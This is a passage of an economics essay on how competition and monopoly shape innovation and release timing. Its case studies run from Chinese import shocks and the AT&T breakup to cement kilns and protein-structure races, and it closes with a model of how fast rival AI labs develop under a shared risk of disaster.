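Allowing mergers all the way to monopoly reduces innovation by about 7 percent compared with stopping at three firms. This understates the effect of monopoly itself, because even under the loosest rule the industry averages almost six firms over the whole simulation. The published paper concludes that blocking mergers once three or fewer firms remain is about right. Stricter rules would preserve more competition but make it harder for owners to sell their companies, which would reduce the reward for investing in them.

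Consolidation in the disk drive industry stopped at three firms, so the estimates for one and two firms rely on a model, as does the estimate for Intel without AMD. The 2016 draft attributes the steep rise to preemption.

The low incentive to innovate under monopoly may also result from the estimated demand for storage, perhaps as much as from monopoly itself. The 2019 slides report that a 1 percent price increase reduces sales by about 1.04 percent, so customers spend almost the same amount whatever the price. With such demand, halving a monopolist's costs would raise its profit by only about 3 percent, unless something limited its price. A firm with rivals could gain much more by taking sales from them.

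Igami and Uetake note that processors and operating systems, not disk drives, determine when people replace their computers. A processor monopolist can therefore bring forward its next sale by making a faster chip, but a disk-drive monopolist has much less power to prompt upgrades by improving its product. This could explain why removing rivals slightly speeds up innovation in the processor model and slows it in the disk-drive model. However, innovation means faster chips in the first model and more productive manufacturing in the second.

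## What happened when competition was increased or reduced

The estimates of how Intel or a disk-drive maker would behave without rivals come from models. Other economists have studied events that changed how much competition firms actually faced, such as a trade agreement or a court order. They compare the firms or technologies that the event affected with similar ones that it didn't. If patents rise by 10 percent in the first group and 4 percent in the second, they attribute the extra 6 percentage points to the event. This is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which critics of these studies often doubt.

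### Chinese imports and European firms

When China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, European countries limited imports of Chinese textiles and clothing with quotas that went back decades and varied almost at random between products. Quotas covered 77 percent of cotton fabrics but 2 percent of wool fabrics, and all women's dresses but only 5 percent of men's trousers. Europe abolished the quotas in 2002 and 2005, and imports of the affected products from China rose by an average of 240 percent.

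Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, used this event and the wider growth of Chinese trade to study firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. Across all industries, firms' patenting rose by 3.2 percent for every ten-percentage-point rise in China's share of their industry's imports. In textiles and clothing, where the quotas helped separate the effect of imports from other influences, the estimate was about 20 percent. Firms that faced more Chinese competition also spent more on research, had more computers per worker and became more productive. Later patents cited theirs about as often as before, so they don't seem to have been patenting trivial improvements just to deter copying.

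Imports also shifted employment toward more inventive firms, as firms with few patents lost the most jobs and were the most likely to close. Bloom and colleagues attribute about 14 percent of the growth in patents per worker between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese imports, but less than half of that came from firms inventing more. The rest came from inventive firms employing a larger share of workers and less inventive firms closing.

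Imports from rich countries had little or no effect, which is surprising if competition in general spurs innovation. One possible reason is that Chinese firms could undercut Europe's old products but could not yet match its new ones. A hypothetical firm that earns $10 million a year from an old product and would earn $12 million from a new one gains $2 million by switching. If cheap imports cut the old product's profit to $4 million without affecting the new one's, the firm gains $8 million by switching. A Japanese rival that could match both products would reduce both profits, so the gain might not rise. Imports can also make research cheaper by freeing skilled workers from the old product to work on a new one.

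### Did European patents really rise?

Bloom and colleagues added one to every firm's patent count before calculating the growth in patents, because many firms had none in some years and zero has no logarithm. *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"* (Campbell and Mau, 2020) shows that this step can create an effect where there is none. The table gives the paper's figures for textile firms.

| | 2000 | 2005 | Change |
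|---|---|---|---|
| Patents per firm, products with quotas | 0.72 | 0.042 | −94% |
| Patents per firm, other products | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% |
| Patents plus one, products with quotas | 1.72 | 1.042 | −39% |
| Patents plus one, other products | 2.97 | 1.11 | −63% |

Patent counts fell sharply both for firms facing Chinese competition and for other firms, because many recent applications were still pending when the data were collected. The percentage fall was the same in both groups, but adding one to each firm's count makes it look smaller for firms that had few patents to begin with. The firms facing Chinese competition started with fewer patents, so they appear to have done better than the others.

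Bloom and colleagues had run one test that should have avoided this problem, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it. When Campbell and Mau used the actual patent counts, the positive relationship between Chinese competition and patents disappeared. In the version the original team had intended to run, more Chinese competition was associated with fewer patents. That isn't strong evidence that competition reduced patenting, because this version does little to control for lasting differences between industries.

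Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) argue in *A reply to Campbell and Mau* that the criticism concerns only one of their nine results. The others deal with productivity, computers and the shift of work toward more advanced firms. Price changes are also unlikely to explain the productivity result, because firms facing Chinese competition cut their prices, which would tend to make them look less productive. Their original study is therefore better evidence that competition made European firms adopt technology than that it made them invent more.

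### Chinese imports and American firms

In the United States, the same surge in imports seems to have reduced invention. In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) matched patents to 6,081 listed companies and compared industries that faced more Chinese competition between 1991 and 2007 with those that faced less. American demand could affect both imports and patents, so they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict each industry's Chinese imports. Those sales should mainly reflect China's growing ability to produce.

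For each percentage point of the American market that Chinese imports gained, a company's patents fell by about 1.4 percent, its research spending by about 1 percent, and its worldwide sales by 0.8 percent. Research spending fell only slightly faster than sales, so much of the decline in invention came from companies getting smaller. Patents by universities and government bodies in the same technologies did not fall, which suggests that these fields had not simply run out of things to discover.

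The estimated decline in patenting depends on how the researchers treat two industries. American computer companies were patenting more and more long before Chinese imports arrived, while chemical companies were not, and Chinese imports later grew much faster in computers. If the calculation ignores this, the estimated decline is only about a fifth as large and could easily be due to chance. Autor and colleagues give a good reason to account for it: future Chinese imports are otherwise correlated with higher patenting in 1975–1991, before they could have caused it. Allowing for the two industries removes this false pattern. Subtracting the earlier trends also produces a clear decline, without any special treatment of computers or chemicals.

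### Why the two studies might disagree

Different methods probably don't explain why studies found a decline in American patents but an increase in European ones. Autor and colleagues applied the European method, which uses textile quotas, to American data and still found a decline, though the sample was small and the margin of error wide. Griffith and Van Reenen report that Bloom and other economists applied the American method to European data and still found an increase. If Campbell and Mau are right, though, there may have been no increase in Europe.

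Economists on both sides have suggested that the inverted-U could reconcile the findings. European markets were less competitive in the 1990s because of regulation and barriers between countries, so imports may have pushed Europe up the rising side of the curve and the United States down the falling side. But a curve that rises and then falls can fit almost any pair of results unless someone first measures where each market lies on it.

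A more testable version concerns the gap between leading and lagging firms, which earlier research had found to be wider in American industries. In the inverted-U model, tougher competition discourages lagging firms from innovating. Autor and colleagues compared stronger and weaker firms within the same industries by sales per worker, capital per worker, profitability and debt. Patents fell more at the weaker firms on all four measures, but the difference was statistically significant only for capital per worker. At firms with little capital or low profits, patenting also fell proportionally more than firm size.

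The European study likewise found that imports did the most damage to technologically weak firms, but the two studies differ in their findings about the average firm that survived. Autor and colleagues suggest that the shock may also have been milder in Europe, whose trade with China was more balanced.

Neither study provides much evidence about monopoly, because most of these firms had domestic rivals before the imports arrived. Both studies also exclude the Chinese firms' inventions, so the industry as a whole could have invented more even if a country's own firms patented less.

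### Opening up AT&T's patents

AT&T was a real monopoly, and the US government forced it to change twice. In 1956 AT&T settled a lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. In 1984 the government broke it up. Different papers study the two events, and the papers are easy to confuse. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a 2020 paper for the break-up, but the paper that Watzinger and three other economists published that year is about the patents.

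In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared patents owned by the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, with closely matched patents owned by others. They counted how many later patents cited each group. A chart from the American Economic Association shows that citations to the two groups moved together before the settlement. According to an earlier version of the paper, inventions that built on Bell's patents increased by 17 percent afterward, mostly because of young and small companies.

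The lasting gain was entirely outside telecommunications. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* explains that Bell's local companies refused to connect any telephone not made by Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm. Other companies could now use Bell's technology for free, but they could not sell telephones made with it to Bell's customers. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so free access to its technology was enough.

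Some of these inventors might otherwise have built on someone else's technology, so the citations may overstate the increase in total innovation. The royalty-free licensing covered only patents that Bell already had, so it could not discourage the inventions behind them. Requiring free licensing of all future patents might reduce the incentive to invent.

### Breaking up AT&T

In the 1970s, AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service and about 85 percent of long-distance service, and had 82 percent of the telephone equipment market. Competitors complained that it used its local lines to shut them out of the other two businesses. The government sued in 1974, and AT&T agreed to a settlement in January 1982. Two years later, its local companies became seven independent "Baby Bells", which had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines and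 could not manufacture equipment.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared technologies Bell had worked in with similar ones it had not. After the breakup settlement, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's technologies than expected from the comparison group, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. This amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year between 1982 and 1990. The patents also covered a wider range of technical approaches.

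Patenting by Bell's successor companies fell by about 107 a year, or 24 percent, although they produced as many important inventions as before. Other companies must therefore have produced the whole gain, adding almost 1,200 patents a year. Many of them were probably newcomers, since the number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Bell's local companies also turned to other suppliers, cutting the share of equipment they bought from Western Electric from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

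Griffith and Van Reenen report that in Aamir Hashmi and Johannes Van Biesebroeck's model of the world car industry, existing firms innovate less when a new firm enters, but total innovation rises. Measuring only the former monopolist's innovation would therefore wrongly suggest that innovation in the industry had fallen.

The settlement banned the Baby Bells from making equipment, which removed much of their reason to invent it. AT&T lost customers that had been nearly guaranteed to buy from it, so each improvement might have been worth less. The fall in Bell's own patenting therefore does not show that AT&T had been more inventive because it was a monopoly.

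Companies can also file more patents without inventing more, but research spending in telecommunications rose after the break-up too. The special appeals court for patents that the United States created in 1982 could also have increased patenting around that time, but it covered all technologies, so the comparison group should capture most of its effect. Watzinger and Schnitzer also find it unlikely that changes in regulation explain the increase. This evidence doesn't measure how quickly companies released what they patented, which is where AT&T failed with the answering machine.

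It is less clear which part of the break-up helped. Each Baby Bell still dominated local service in its own region. The main change was that the companies that owned the local lines no longer had a manufacturing business to protect. The study is therefore strong evidence that a monopolist can hold back innovation by excluding other firms, but much weaker evidence about how hard the monopolist itself tries to innovate.

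Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, with patents in oil-related technologies rising by about 15 percent compared with other technologies. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transportation to exclude competing producers and refiners. This second case makes it less likely that the increase after 1984 was a coincidence, though both monopolists had controlled something their rivals could not do without.

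### When firms colluded

The best evidence for the opposite conclusion comes from cartels, in which firms agree not to compete on price. Hyo Kang studied prosecuted cartels in the United States and found that innovation was higher while they operated than after the authorities had suppressed them. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Kang attributes this to the cartels' profits, which paid for research that their members would otherwise have struggled to fund. This is one of Schumpeter's arguments for market power.

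If that explanation is right, the benefit comes from having money and doesn't require a lack of competition. The finding should then matter most in industries where firms have good ideas but can't borrow.

The cartels may not have caused the extra innovation. Firms choose when to collude, and a cartel may fall apart when demand drops, which is also when its members would cut research. Prosecuted cartels may also be unusual, because the authorities never find some cartels.

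Even if the cartels did cause it, a monopoly might not have the same effect. Members of a cartel stop competing on price but can still compete in research. A member that finds a cheaper way to make the product earns more at the agreed price and is in a stronger position if the agreement collapses. If the same firms merge into one, they stop competing in research too.

Clement reports that George Symeonidis studied the laws against cartels that Britain introduced in the late 1950s and found that cartels had significantly reduced labor productivity. This does not directly contradict Kang, because firms with comfortable profits might pay for more research and still run their factories badly.

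### Producers that lost their protection

Schmitz helped develop the theory that monopolists avoid disruptive changes, and got the idea partly from comparing iron ore mines in different countries. Productivity rose where producers faced tough foreign competition, as in North America, but not where they faced little. Schmitz and José Galdon-Sanchez traced the improvement to changes in work rules, such as which workers may do which jobs.

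The changes in work rules suggest that average productivity rose only partly because the worst mines closed. The mines could presumably have made these changes earlier, so the delay was in adopting better methods rather than inventing them. The switchover theory gives one reason for the delay, which is that a dispute that stops production costs more when each ton is very profitable. Employees may also resist new rules until foreign competition threatens their jobs, in which case the owners' incentives only partly explain the delay.

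Schmitz and two other economists found that American cement producers changed their work rules and became more productive after foreign competition increased. Schmitz and Holmes found that American shipping companies, which had substantial monopoly power on the water, became much more efficient once railroads and later trucks competed with them.

American electric utilities were closer to secure monopolies because the law protected them from competitors. Clement cites a 2007 study by Kira Fabrizio, Nancy Rose and Catherine Wolfram, who found that replacing regulated monopolies with a more market-based system made power generation modestly more efficient. But regulators had also limited the utilities' prices. A utility that must pass its savings on to customers has little reason to cut costs, so some of the improvement may have come from changing the regulation rather than from competition.

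### How close the cases come to monopoly

The last column of the table describes each market before the change, or during the collusion in the case of cartels.

| Change | Outcome measured | Direction | Distance from true monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| European firms faced more Chinese imports | Patents, computers and productivity | Up, though critics dispute the rise in patents | Far: most firms already had rivals |
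| American firms faced more Chinese imports | Patents and research spending | Down, especially at weaker firms | Far: most firms already had rivals |
| AT&T had to license its patents for free (1956) | Later inventions that built on them | Up, but only outside telecommunications | Very close, and the monopoly stayed in place |
| The government broke up AT&T (1984) | Telecommunications patents | Up overall, but down at Bell's successors | Very close: Bell dominated every part of the business |
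| The government broke up Standard Oil (1911) | Oil-related patents | Up | Close: one company controlled transportation |
| American firms formed cartels | Innovation | Higher during collusion | Moderate: no price competition, but separate research |
| Britain outlawed cartels (late 1950s) | Labor productivity | Up | Moderate: no price competition, but separate firms |
| Iron ore producers faced foreign competition | Productivity | Up | Moderate: several producers with little outside competition |
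| Market-based systems replaced electricity monopolies | Efficiency of power generation | Slightly up | Very close, but regulators limited prices |

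## Why firms hold back or hurry what they could already release

The iron ore mines that changed their work rules when foreign ore arrived could have done so years earlier, and AT&T had a working answering machine long before its customers could lease one. In both cases, the invention already existed and the firms only had to decide when to introduce it.

A firm often gains by waiting, because equipment gets cheaper and other people discover its faults. But the firm also forgoes the profit it would have earned in the meantime, and a rival may go first. Companies face the same trade-off whether they are releasing a product or adopting one. Most of the theory is about adoption, and so are the examples below.

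### The date a monopolist would choose

In the earlier example, a method that cut the cost of a product from $60 to $50 a unit was worth $225 a year to a secure monopolist. Suppose installing it costs $4,000 today and the cost falls to $400 over 12 years, quickly at first and then more slowly. After *t* years it is:

installation cost = 400 + 25(12 − *t*)²

After *t* years, the cost of installing the method is falling at a rate of 50(12 − *t*) dollars a year. The monopolist loses $225 a year by waiting, so it comes out ahead as long as the cost is falling faster than that. The rate drops to $225 after seven and a half years, so the monopolist installs the method then, for $906. These numbers are invented and exclude interest.

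### Two firms that can preempt each other

Now suppose two firms share the market. While both use the old method, each earns $178 a year. If only one has the new method, it earns $400 and the other earns $100. If both have it, each earns $278.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analyzed this kind of contest. The reasoning runs backward from the firm that installs later:

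1. Once its rival has the method, the follower gains $178 a year by installing it too (from $100 to $278). It waits until the installation cost is falling by only $178 a year, which happens after 8.4 years.
2. A leader that didn't have to worry about being overtaken would gain $222 a year (from $178 to $400) and would install after 7.6 years. Over 20 years it would earn $4,015 after paying for installation, and the follower would earn $3,926.
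3. The follower would rather have the leader's place, and can take it by installing slightly before 7.6 years. The other firm can then go slightly before that, and so on.
4. This stops after 3.6 years. Going any earlier would cost so much that a firm would rather be the follower.

At that point the leader can expect to earn $300 a year more than the follower for 4.9 years, a total of $1,467. But it also pays $2,183 for installation, which is $1,467 more than the follower's $716. The extra installation cost cancels the whole gain from being first, so both firms earn $3,615. Each would have earned more as the follower in a contest without a race. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, and find that it does not hold in general with more than two firms.

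The race is partly wasteful, but it gives customers a slightly lower price four years sooner. It speeds up only the leader's installation, and the follower still installs after 8.4 years.

### When both firms wait

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date. This can happen in the example. When both firms install together, each gains only $100 a year, so the best date for the pair is after ten years, and each then earns $4,056. A firm that installed earlier would keep its lead only until the other installed, either at the 8.4-year mark or immediately if that date had passed. It could earn at most $4,015, so neither firm has a reason to go early.

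The race is also stable in this example, so which outcome occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If the only firm with the new method earned more than about $433 a year instead of $400, the race would be the only stable outcome.

Reinganum had reached a different result in *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981). There, too, a firm loses profit by waiting but can install more cheaply later, and a firm that adopts before its rival profits at the rival's expense. But both firms commit to their dates in advance. In the example, one firm would commit to 7.6 years and the other to 8.4. The follower might prefer to be the leader, but it can't change its date. The firms would not both commit to year ten, because a firm that knew its rival was bound to that date would install after 7.6 years and profit from the lead until then. Even identical firms therefore adopt at different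 dates.

| | Earliest installation | Second installation | Each firm's earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 7.5 years | None | Not comparable |
| Two firms, dates fixed in advance | 7.6 years | 8.4 years | $4,015 and $3,926 |
| Two firms, race | 3.6 years | 8.4 years | $3,615 each |
| Two firms, both wait | 10 years | 10 years | $4,056 each |

The monopolist's date falls in the middle. With the same technology and customers, adding a rival could bring the new method four years sooner or delay it by two and a half years. Reinganum's assumption suits a firm that must sign a construction contract years ahead, while Fudenberg and Tirole's suits one that can watch its rival and move at short notice.

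The new technology may also start out worse than the old one. *Disruptive Timing* models an incumbent that earns monopoly profits until an entrant arrives with an immature technology. To switch, the incumbent must pay a fixed cost and give up the experience it has built up with its own technology. It may do best to wait until the new technology improves before switching, even though the entrant takes some of its customers in the meantime. So a dominant firm that responds slowly isn't necessarily complacent. The entrant may also gain by waiting, if entering later makes it harder for the incumbent to justify a response.

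### Cement kilns

Cement is a good industry for studying these effects because the technology is easy to identify and rivals are easy to count. A precalciner kiln heats the raw materials before they enter the main kiln, which cuts energy use by 25–35 percent. Any producer can order one from specialist engineering firms. Trucking cement is expensive, so plants compete mostly with others nearby. Some American plants have dozens of nearby rivals, while others have almost none.

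In *Finding Mr. Schumpeter* (2017), Macher, Miller and Osborne followed 460 older American kilns from 1973 to 2013. Their owners replaced 144 with precalciner kilns and closed 244 without replacing them. The other 72 were still running at the end. For each kiln in each year, the researchers counted competing plants within about 400 miles, adjusting the distance for gasoline prices, and estimated how that number affected the chance of replacement.

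Plants with more rivals were less likely to install a precalciner. Having 10 percent more competitors was associated with a 14 to 24 percent lower chance of installing one in a given year, relative to an average chance of 1.8 percent. Strong local demand attracts both rivals and investment, which would hide some of this effect, so Macher and colleagues predicted the current number of rivals from the number 20 years earlier. Without that step, the estimate is about half the size of the comparable main result. The published version, Macher, Miller and Osborne (2021), reports an effect in the same direction.

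Their explanation is scale, since a plant with many rivals sells less cement over which to spread the cost of a new kiln. The running example shows the same effect. With ten firms instead of two, the first to install the new method would gain $149 a year, but the last would gain only $21. Even at the lowest installation cost of $400, the last firm would need 19 years to recover its money. It might close instead, and cement plants with more rivals were more likely to shut their old kilns. So low adoption in a competitive area doesn't mean that all its old kilns stayed in use.

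Macher and colleagues looked for signs of preemption and found none. For example, a plant's decision didn't clearly depend on how many of its neighbors already had precalciners. They suggest that with about 20 competitors, one plant's adoption may affect the others too little to start a race. They cite other studies that did find preemption in monopolies and markets with few firms. In their theoretical model, competition can speed up the earliest installations while reducing the number of firms that ever adopt.

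They estimate that a large rise in the fuel savings from a new kiln would increase a monopolist's yearly chance of adopting one by nearly five percentage points, and would increase the chance for a plant with 30 rivals by much less. I put less weight on the monopoly figure than on the general pattern, since few plants had close to no rivals.

### Cable networks and security fixes

American cable television companies in the late 1990s were much closer to monopolies, but some operated in cities that owned an electric utility and could plausibly build a cable network too. In *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable Tv Markets*, Seamans found that cable companies upgraded their systems to carry signals in both directions 20 percent faster on average in these cities. The difference disappeared where a state had passed a law restricting such cities, which suggests that the threat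 of entry caused it, and not some other feature of towns with their own utilities.

The published study, *Fighting City Hall*, covers more than 3,000 cable systems and finds that those that upgraded faster under threat were then slower to offer the new products that the upgrade made possible. Seamans takes this as a sign that the companies upgraded to keep the city out. A network that could carry new services may have been enough to discourage the city, even if customers could not buy them yet. But if the new products became ready everywhere at about the same time, part of the delay may simply be that systems that upgraded early had longer to wait for them.

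Security fixes for software are a purer case of release timing, because the customer already owns the product and usually pays nothing for the fix. The same flaw often appears in several companies' programs. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies to estimate how competition affects the time each company takes to release a fix. Companies released fixes sooner when direct rivals shared the flaw, and also when companies in other markets did. Customer choice can't explain the second effect. A likely reason is that one company's fix alerts attackers to the flaw, which leaves the other companies' customers exposed. However, a flaw that many companies share may also get more publicity, which would hurry them even without competition.

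In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) found that web browser makers issued security fixes faster when the market was more concentrated, although the advantage shrank if the maker was too dominant. Browsers are free and their makers earn money from advertising, so a company with more users has more income to protect.

### What hurrying does to quality

In Fudenberg and Tirole's race, the leader pays more to release early. It could instead release something worse. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this loss of quality among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists compete for credit, not profit, but they also have to choose when to publish. A team that works longer gets a more accurate structure but runs a greater risk that another team will publish first.

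Biologists deposit protein structures in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used these scores to measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein. They measured importance by using what scientists knew about a protein before starting, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive.

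The more promising proteins, near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile), were 60 percent more likely than those near the bottom (the 10th) to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, but the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle of the field to about the bottom quarter.

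The difficulty of working on important proteins may explain only part of the decline in quality. Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who had less interest in publishing first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists'. Difficulty alone should have reduced the quality of their work on promising proteins just as much, but the decline was smaller. In a survey experiment, researchers from several fields also expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when Hill and Stein described a project as more competitive.

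The prize for winning doesn't have to be enormous to make teams hurry. Hill and Stein found in their companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that the losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal.

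Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, because improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse. With a wider range of assumptions about the cost of an experiment, the estimate runs from $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

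Competition in this field brought the first published structure forward by two months, but it brought a good structure forward by less and might even have delayed it. Speed is therefore a poor measure of success unless the products being compared are equally good. How much this matters depends on how hard the flaws are to fix. A rough structure can still be useful to other scientists, and a software company can often correct an early release with an update instead of starting again.

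### AT&T's magnetic recorder

AT&T's answering machine is the best-known example of a monopolist refusing to release something it had already built. Much of the story comes from Mark Clark's study of the company's records. The work began with the telegraphone, a Danish invention of 1898 that recorded sound on steel wire. The Bell Labs engineer Clarence Hickman wrote in a letter, reproduced in *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999), that the wire had to run at about six feet per second to work well. Hickman replaced it with thin tape, which gave much better recordings at about nine inches per second. For six months in 1934, a machine answered calls to Bell Labs and invited callers to leave a message, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*.

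The executives' worry about callers' privacy was also a worry about revenue. One wrote in 1930 that a recording device on the line "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". The firm that had tried to sell the telegraphone in America claimed that AT&T feared losing up to a third of its business, because callers would stop using the telephone for shady deals and affairs. That figure deserves little trust, because the firm blamed AT&T for the telegraphone's failure.

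This fear would have affected a monopolist more than a competing company. Suppose selling recorders would earn $3 million a year but frighten callers into spending $10 million less on calls. A monopolist would lose $7 million overall, so it would keep recorders off the market. If ten equal companies shared the telephone business and the lost calls were spread evenly among them, a company that sold recorders would earn $3 million and lose only $1 million, so it would sell them. The replacement effect is similar, but there the new product threatens sales of an older product instead of a service.

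The fear also turned out to be wrong. In a competitive industry, one company might have tried the machine and found that people kept calling, but AT&T's ban on other makers' machines kept anyone from finding out. Tim Wu, a law professor whose book Gizmodo excerpted, sees this as the basic weakness of centralized innovation, in which one organization's mistaken belief can stop a technology altogether. He adds that AT&T suppressed or was slow to market mobile phones, fax machines and fiber optics, among other technologies.

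Wu overstates the secrecy. Bell engineers described their tape recorder in print in the late 1930s, so AT&T did not conceal the whole line of research for sixty years. Factors other than monopoly could also explain the delay. Hickman's machine was about six feet tall, and AT&T had an alternative that was cheaper to develop, if not to use. From 1936, it forwarded small businesses' calls to live operators who wrote down messages, a service Recording History describes as expensive but reliable.

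Demand for magnetic recorders was also weak before AT&T built its own. The American firm that made the telegraphone, an early magnetic recorder, sold no more than about 170 machines, according to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995), which puts much of the blame on bad management. AT&T's hostility can't explain all of the firm's failure, because it sold the machines for dictation as well as for telephone calls.

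The release around 1950 followed the rules that let in other makers, which suggests that competition forced AT&T to act. But better magnetic tape was also reaching America from Germany around then, so the machines might have appeared anyway.

Answering machines based on the ordinary phonograph were already on sale in the United States in the 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to the private telephone systems of large firms. Immature tape technology can't explain this, since they didn't use tape. AT&T feared losing calls, and its monopoly let it act on that fear for about thirty years. Without the monopoly, some Americans would probably have had answering machines in the 1920s, though perhaps not good or cheap ones.

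## Economic models of AI development by one firm or several

AT&T held back the answering machine because it feared losing calls. Economists who model AI consider a much larger danger, a disaster that would end the profits of every firm in the industry, even those that did nothing to cause it. In the older theory, a firm that hurries may overpay or release a shoddy product, but it can't accidentally ruin its rivals.

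A monopolist has two reasons for caution when a disaster could hurt every firm in the industry. It would bear the industry's whole loss, whereas a firm with rivals considers only its own share. It may also have more profit to protect. In Arrow's argument, a monopolist's existing profit only reduces what it gains from inventing, but here the invention could destroy that profit.

### When a racing lab accepts delay

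*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several AI developers ("labs") during a period of rapid progress. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research, and research that makes its models more capable. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later model safer. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

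At the end, one lab wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership, and every lab also has some value of its own. A disaster at any lab leaves all of them with nothing. Gan finds that a racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the *value of a month*. It is the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took a month longer. Cumulative hazard adds up the monthly rates of disaster. A small total is nearly the same as a probability, while a total of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of disaster.
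- N is the number of labs.
- r is the discount rate, or how much a lab loses by receiving its income a month later. Gan assumes 0.25 percent a month, which is 3 percent a year.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning the prize.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan assumes a half.

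With three labs, the formula gives 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

For example, suppose each of three labs will be worth $100 billion if there is no disaster, and the winner gets another $300 billion. (The amounts are invented, but the proportions are Gan's.) Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its expected value is $200 billion. If one lab takes a month longer, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion. Receiving its money later costs it another $0.5 billion.

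The lab will therefore wait only if the delay raises its own chance of survival by enough to be worth $5.5 billion, or 2.75 percent of its expected payoff. Because this lab creates only a third of the industry's danger, its own delay cuts the hazard by 2.75 percent only if a delay by all three labs would cut it by three times as much, which is the 8.3 percent in the formula.

Someone who owned all three labs would lose nothing from business stealing, because the $5 billion that the slower lab loses goes to the other two. The owner would lose only the $0.5 billion from waiting, and the delay would make all $600 billion safer instead of $200 billion. The owner would accept a month's delay at all three labs if it cut the hazard by just 0.25 percent.

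Gan's proofs cover two or more labs, but the formula can also be applied to one. Setting N = 1 removes the contest and leaves r, or 0.25 percent. The same condition holds under a common rule that slows every lab equally, so the model's results for a common rule also apply to a single lab.

### From three labs to one

| | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of disaster |
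|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for being early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or one lab | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the slowdown comes from removing the last rival. Going from three labs to two adds about 10 months, while going from two to one adds about 41.

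Even 0.06 percent of computing power is more research than it seems, because Gan assumes that each lab's computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months it has grown nearly 3,000-fold, and 0.06 percent of it is about three times as much as a racing lab spends on research at the start.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of disaster from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth, so Gan chose the value of κ that makes three labs spend half their computing power on research and finish in 18 months. The speed of three labs is therefore an input to the model, which is used to calculate how much slower they would go under other conditions. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would take 29.4 months.

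The results also depend on safety research advancing while labs wait. Otherwise, a slower lab would only be exposed to danger for longer, and in Gan's scenario neither racing labs nor a sole lab would have any reason to slow down.

Another important assumption is how the danger depends on the number of labs. In the main version, one lab is as dangerous as three that spend the same share of their computing power on research. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, so removing a lab makes the industry safer. On the same scale as before, two labs would then need a hazard cut of 7.5 percent to accept a month's delay. That is not much less than three labs need, so a merger that leaves two labs hardly weakens the incentive to race. A sole lab would need a cut of 0.75 percent and would take about 55 months instead of 69.

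Gan also holds each lab's computing power fixed regardless of the number of labs, whereas a real merger would combine it. In this model, the extra computing power would not speed up a sole lab, because the lab could use a smaller share of it for research and keep the same schedule.

Finally, Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' decisions. A lab that kept a finished model for internal use would do just as well as one that sold it, so Gan's analysis covers the pace of development but not of release. Revenue could change the results in either direction. A sole lab that could charge more for a better model would lose more than 0.25 percent by waiting a month, while one that already earned a lot from its old model would have more to lose in a disaster.

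### Dividing the same resources among more firms

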